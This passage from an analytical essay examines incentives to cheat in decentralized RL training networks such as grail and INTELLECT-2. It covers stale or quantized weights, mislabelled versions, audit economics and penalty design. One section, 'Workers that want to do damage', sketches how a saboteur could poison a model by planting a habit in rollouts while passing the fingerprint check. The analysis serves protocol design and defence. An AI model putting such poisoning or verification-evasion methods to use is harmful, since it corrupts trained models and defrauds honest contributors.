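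Starting early also helps a worker, because the batch closes once it is full. Jaghouar and colleagues report that better-connected machines received each checkpoint earlier and began generating before the others. A worker could gain a larger lead by using the predictable task seeds to prepare its answers in advance with old weights. It could upload them as soon as the counter moved, ten minutes before the first honest file arrived. The honest workers filled the batch only 12 minutes after that file.

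In grail, the time saved mattered more. Miners stopped generating while they downloaded a checkpoint, and the window ended after six minutes even if the download hadn't finished. At 400 Mb/s, downloading the full checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 3 GB, takes a minute and leaves five for generating.

### Pay by the fourth power

grail's pay rule turned small differences in speed into large differences in income. Templar Research divides each miner's valid rollouts by the total for the window and raises this share to the fourth power. The miner's pay is proportional to the result:

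pay of miner i ∝ (rollouts of miner i / rollouts of all miners)⁴

The developers' later software kept the exponent of 4 and counted only unique valid rollouts.

The rule discourages miners from splitting their work over several identities. A miner that divides its rollouts equally between two accounts gets 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 of its original score, and with ten accounts it gets a thousandth. The rule also strongly rewards speed. The best miner produced 7,000 rollouts per window, 55 times the default program's 128, and earned about nine million times the score.

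A miner that produces 10% more rollouts raises its score by 46%, and 2.4% more rollouts are enough to raise it by 10%. The table shows how much a miner on a 400 Mb/s connection would gain by keeping its old weights and generating for the whole window.

| What the honest miner has to fetch | Time left to generate | Output from skipping | Score from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 7-billion-parameter checkpoint | 80 s | 4.5 times | 410 times |
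| Full 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint | 300 s | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| One patch, 7-billion-parameter model | 356 s | 1.01 times | 1.04 times |
| Full checkpoint and nine patches after a missed update | 45 s | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The patches that Miahi and Belilovsky describe almost eliminate the gain from using old weights in an ordinary window. But a miner that has missed one patch and follows the published recovery procedure can generate for only an eighth of the window and earns almost nothing. It could earn its normal pay by using the old weights instead.

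These multiples apply to the miner's score. Its pay rises less because all miners share a fixed total. If a miner with 10% of the total score doubles its own, it gets 18% of the pay. The title of grail's April 2026 release includes a cap of 5,000 unique rollouts, presumably per miner and window. A miner at such a cap would earn no more by working faster, so it could gain from cheating only by cutting its costs.

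### Running cheaper weights

Ong and colleagues list lower precision, along with pruning or merging weights, as a way for companies that sell inference to cut costs. INTELLECT-2 would shrink from 62 GB to 31 GB in an 8-bit format and to about 16 GB in a 4-bit one. A 4-bit copy should fit on one RTX 3090, which has 24 GB of memory, so a contributor with four of these cards could run four copies instead of one.

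Quantization can also speed up each copy. To generate each token, a GPU has to move the weights from its main memory to the small, fast memory beside its processors, and Ong and colleagues explain that this movement limits generation speed. Halving the size of the weights could therefore nearly double the speed for a single answer. The benefit shrinks when the GPU generates many answers together, because it then moves the weights once to produce a token for every answer.

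A miner that writes its answers with a smaller model still needs the right weights for the fingerprint, so it saves computation but not the download. In grail's own benchmark, an A100 generated about 3 rollouts per second with the 7-billion-parameter model and could fingerprint about 5. By this estimate, an honest miner with eight cards does best with five generating and three fingerprinting, which gives 15 rollouts per second. If a small model is ten times as fast, one card can generate 30 per second and the other seven can fingerprint them. That doubles the miner's output and raises its score 16-fold, which would take a miner with 10% of the total score to 64%.

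This pay rule rewards both abuses that Templar Research found on its live network. Miners who generated with a smaller model saved most of the work, and miners who planted the solution in the opening tokens got much shorter answers. A rollout paid the same whatever its length, so a miner that cut its answers to a fifth could have produced up to five times as many rollouts and scored up to 625 times as high. Neither abuse involved an old checkpoint, but the checks may not have been able to detect old checkpoints, so this is little evidence of how common they were.

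### Inside the staleness window and outside it

A staleness window lets workers skip some downloads while still labeling their rollouts truthfully. If a trainer accepts rollouts up to four versions old and the normal schedule makes them two versions old, a worker can use version 41 for the updates of versions 43, 44 and 45 and then fetch version 44. It downloads every third version, which at INTELLECT-2's sizes would cut its traffic from 4 TB a day to about 1.4 TB. This worker gains nothing from a false label as long as the trainer pays the same for every rollout in the window.

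To use a version older than the window allows, a worker has to lie about which version it used, and the additional savings are small. Downloading every third version already avoids 67% of the traffic, compared with 75% for every fourth and 90% for every tenth. The older the version, the more its outputs differ from those of the version the worker claims, which should make the fraud easier to detect. A worker that only wants to save traffic should therefore stay close to the edge of the window, but one that stockpiles answers gains more the further ahead it prepares them.

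Because grail accepted only one checkpoint per window, a miner had to mislabel a rollout to save anything by using old weights, even when the weights were only one window behind. This broke grail's rules, though Prime Intellect's run would have accepted weights that old.

### When cheating pays

Let R be the pay for a rollout and S the penalty for a worker that a validator catches. The audit rate q is the share of rollouts that validators check, and the detection rate d is the chance that a check exposes a rollout from the wrong weights. Cheating saves the worker g per rollout.

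If an honest rollout costs c to produce, an honest worker earns R − c. A cheating worker's costs are c − g, but with probability q × d it loses its pay and also the penalty. On average it earns

R − (c − g) − q × d × (R + S)

Subtracting the honest worker's profit leaves g − q × d × (R + S), so cheating pays when

g > q × d × (R + S)

For example, suppose the saving is a tenth of the pay (g = 0.1R), the penalty is ten times the pay (S = 10R), and the audit rate is 5%. Then R + S = 11R.

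| Detection rate d | Expected loss from cheating | Net result of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 × 1 × 11R = 0.55R | loses 0.45R |
| 18% | 0.05 × 0.18 × 11R = 0.1R | about even |
| 0.5% | 0.05 × 0.005 × 11R = 0.00275R | gains 0.097R |

The first row roughly describes a worker that runs an entirely different model for both the answer and the fingerprint. The last row could describe a worker that uses a neighbouring version, for which nobody has published a detection rate. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that workers have an incentive to be honest on every rollout because they don't know which ones validators will check, but random checks create this incentive only if the detection rate is high enough.

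With d at 0.5%, even auditing every rollout wouldn't deter the worker, because the expected loss would rise to 0.005 × 11R = 0.055R, less than the 0.1R saved. At the original audit rate, the penalty would have to be 399 times the pay for a rollout to make the worker indifferent.

A large penalty also hits honest workers when a check raises a false alarm. If honest rollouts fail a check at a rate f, the honest worker has an expected loss too, and the condition becomes

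g > q × (d − f) × (R + S)

If f is 0.1% and d is 0.5%, the penalty has four fifths of the effect it would have if f were zero. If a check flags neighbouring versions only as often as it flags honest rollouts, d − f is zero, and no penalty deters workers from using those versions.

### How large the penalties were

grail's ban of about 20 windows cost far more than ten rollouts. A miner that produced 128 rollouts per window lost the pay for 2,560 of them. With the same 5% audit rate and a detection rate of only 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.005 × 2,561R = 0.64R, well above a saving of 0.1R. Cheating with a neighbouring checkpoint would have been a bad bet if the sketch had caught even one such rollout in 200.

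Templar Research gives no audit rate, but says that validators sample some of the miners, then some of their rollouts. If they always took 16 rollouts from a miner, the figure would be about 1.6R whatever the miner's size, because a large miner loses more from a ban but has a smaller share of its rollouts checked. If validators examined a given miner in only one window out of ten, the figure would fall to 0.16R.

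The fourth power makes the ban less effective. The saving of 0.1R includes a miner's lower costs but not its higher pay. If a miner doubles its score by skipping a one-minute download, g is about R, which exceeds 0.64R.

A banned miner can rent out its GPUs or use them on another subnet, so a ban costs it only the difference in earnings. If the other work pays 80% as much, a 20-window ban costs four windows of pay. A ban also costs less near the end of a run, when few windows remain, and it costs nothing in the last window.

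The miners earned tokens but paid for electricity and hardware in ordinary money. A fall in the token's price therefore reduces both R and S but not the electricity cost saved by cheating, so cheating becomes more attractive. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's TAO token fell 15% before partly recovering, The Block reported. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15* adds that Covenant's founder accused Steeves of suspending token payments to its subnets. Whether or not the accusation was fair, miners that expect payments to stop have no reason to fear a ban.

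INTELLECT-2's rule was harsher on paper. A worker whose file failed lost a deposit (was "slashed") and was evicted from the pool. Without the amounts, we can't fill in S in the formula. Jaghouar and colleagues call the underlying system a testnet, and tokens on test networks usually have no market value, so eviction may have been the more serious penalty. Many contributors may also have cared more about taking part than about pay. The report thanks 18 of them, mostly by online handle, and one handle, jackminong, matches the name of one of its authors. The behavior of a small pool of enthusiasts and insiders is weak evidence of how strangers would behave for money.

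Eviction deters only workers that could have earned money honestly. The contributor with a 100 Mb/s connection could not, so g is its whole profit from cheating. If its running costs are half its pay, it makes 0.5R on every undetected rollout. In the first row of the table, where every check exposes the fraud, the expected loss of 0.55R is slightly larger than this profit, but only if the 10R penalty is a real deposit and not a loss of future earnings.

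### Workers that want to do damage

For a worker who wants to harm the model, g is the value they place on the damage rather than the compute they save, and the trainer can't estimate it. Such a worker may not care about losing future earnings. Only losing a deposit would cost them anything, and a competitor or a determined prankster might accept that loss.

A worker trying to save money would use a small or quantized model, which differs from the claimed version throughout. A saboteur could instead take version 41, train it slightly to produce some unwanted habit, and submit the altered copy's rollouts as version 41's. The altered copy may be as hard to detect as a neighbouring version. Because the saboteur doesn't need to save compute, it can also run the true version 41 to produce the fingerprint.

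grail's grouping would have given a saboteur additional control, because each miner generated all 16 answers to a task. If the saboteur's model opened every correct answer with the same odd phrase and never used it in a wrong one, the reward would favour the phrase as well as the reasoning. The validator would recompute the rewards and find them correct. grail's check on the first tokens would miss a phrase that the claimed version sometimes uses anyway.

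Trust based on past behaviour offers some protection. grail's trainer took rollouts from miners with high scores, so a newcomer had to deliver valid work before the trainer would use its rollouts. But the newcomer earned money for that work, so a saboteur could build a reputation at little cost.

### Training before the verdict

Unlike INTELLECT-2's trainer, grail's trainer used rollouts while validators were still checking them, so a miner that had just started cheating could influence one window of training before the ban took effect.

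Templar Research found that this did not destabilize learning, and credits the trainer's filters and the miners' wish to keep their good standing. It gives no figures and does not describe a test with deliberately bad rollouts. One window accounts for only three or four updates in the live run, and up to eight in the later 7-billion-parameter runs. A few bad updates out of hundreds are unlikely to ruin a model that then trains on good data.

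One miner could still supply a large share of such a window. The training curves use about 440 tasks with 16 answers each, or 7,040 rollouts per window. If the trainer used these rollouts, and the miners supplied three to four times as many, the best miner's 7,000 made up a quarter to a third of the supply. Because the trainer's filters favoured short, correct answers, an attacker who sent such answers could have supplied an even larger share of the batch. Stable learning also doesn't rule out sabotage, because an unwanted habit can enter the model without lowering its scores.

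Sampling lets through many more bad rollouts than delay does. At a 5% audit rate, 95% of rollouts reach the trainer unchecked in either system. Checking before training stops only the few bad rollouts that validators sample, and protects the model mainly by removing the cheating worker early. grail's validators could do this quickly. If a miner cheats on all 128 of its rollouts in a window and every check would expose it, a 5% sample has a 99.9% chance of catching it in the first window. If each check has only a 0.5% chance of detecting the cheating, that probability falls to about 3%, and the miner would typically continue for some 30 windows.

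The one-window limit may not hold with the replay buffer in grail's later trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky describe a buffer that keeps rollouts from several windows, gives priority to fresher ones and eventually removes old ones. Unless the trainer also deletes a banned miner's rollouts from the buffer, they can influence updates for several windows after the ban.

### What the remedies cost honest slow workers

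Raising the audit rate helps when the detection rate is reasonable, but it uses more compute on the trainer's side and produces more false alarms against honest workers. Suppose an honest rollout fails one check in 10,000 and a single failure leads to a ban. An honest worker that delivers 12,800 rollouts over a run then has a 6% chance of being banned at a 5% audit rate and a 72% chance at a 100% rate. The risk is greater for people with unusual or older hardware, whose rounding differs most from the validator's.

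Paying less for staler rollouts would encourage workers to fetch new weights, but it would also give them a new reason to lie. Say the trainer deducts 20% for each version of delay. A worker with a slow connection that honestly labels its rollout as version 40 gets 0.8R, whereas labelling it 41 would bring the full R. The gain from lying is now 0.2R for a one-version difference, where detection is weakest. In the earlier example, the detection rate needed to deter this would double from 18% to 36%. Honest workers that can't speed up their connections would earn less than those that lie.

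The trainer can discourage stale data without creating this incentive if it pays equally for every rollout within the window and uses fresher ones more often. grail's replay buffer sampled fresher rollouts more often. With equal pay, lying about the version would bring no extra money, and slow workers would keep their income, but the trainer would pay for some rollouts that it rarely used.

A narrower window limits how old a truthfully labelled rollout can be, but it can exclude slow workers. With a limit of one step, INTELLECT-2's trainer would have had to wait 14 minutes for each batch, because the rollouts needed 36 minutes and a round took 22. With two steps, a file made with version 41 had to be ready by minute 44. A worker that needed 20 minutes to download and 30 to generate would finish at minute 50 and miss that update, but a three-step window would still admit its file for the next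 one. Jaghouar and colleagues, however, expect delays of four or five steps to hide the time for broadcasts and checks and to let slower devices contribute, although they want more research on delays beyond two.

Reducing the gain is probably better than increasing the penalty, because it also helps honest slow workers. A patch a hundredth the size of INTELLECT-2's checkpoint would take the 100 Mb/s contributor about 50 seconds to download instead of 83 minutes, which would remove the main reason to keep old weights. Letting a grail miner that missed an update apply the two missing patches directly would remove the same incentive in the case shown in the last row of the download table.

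Templar Research also wants to shorten grail's windows so that rollouts are fresher. This would restore part of the gain from skipping a patch. In a one-minute window, the 3.9 seconds for a normal update is 6.5% of the time, and a miner that skipped it could produce 7% more rollouts and raise its score by 31%. The developers also plan to have miners generate continuously while the next checkpoint downloads in the background. Miners would then be allowed to run the old weights during the download, so grail would need a written version label or a rule that accepts two checkpoints in one window.
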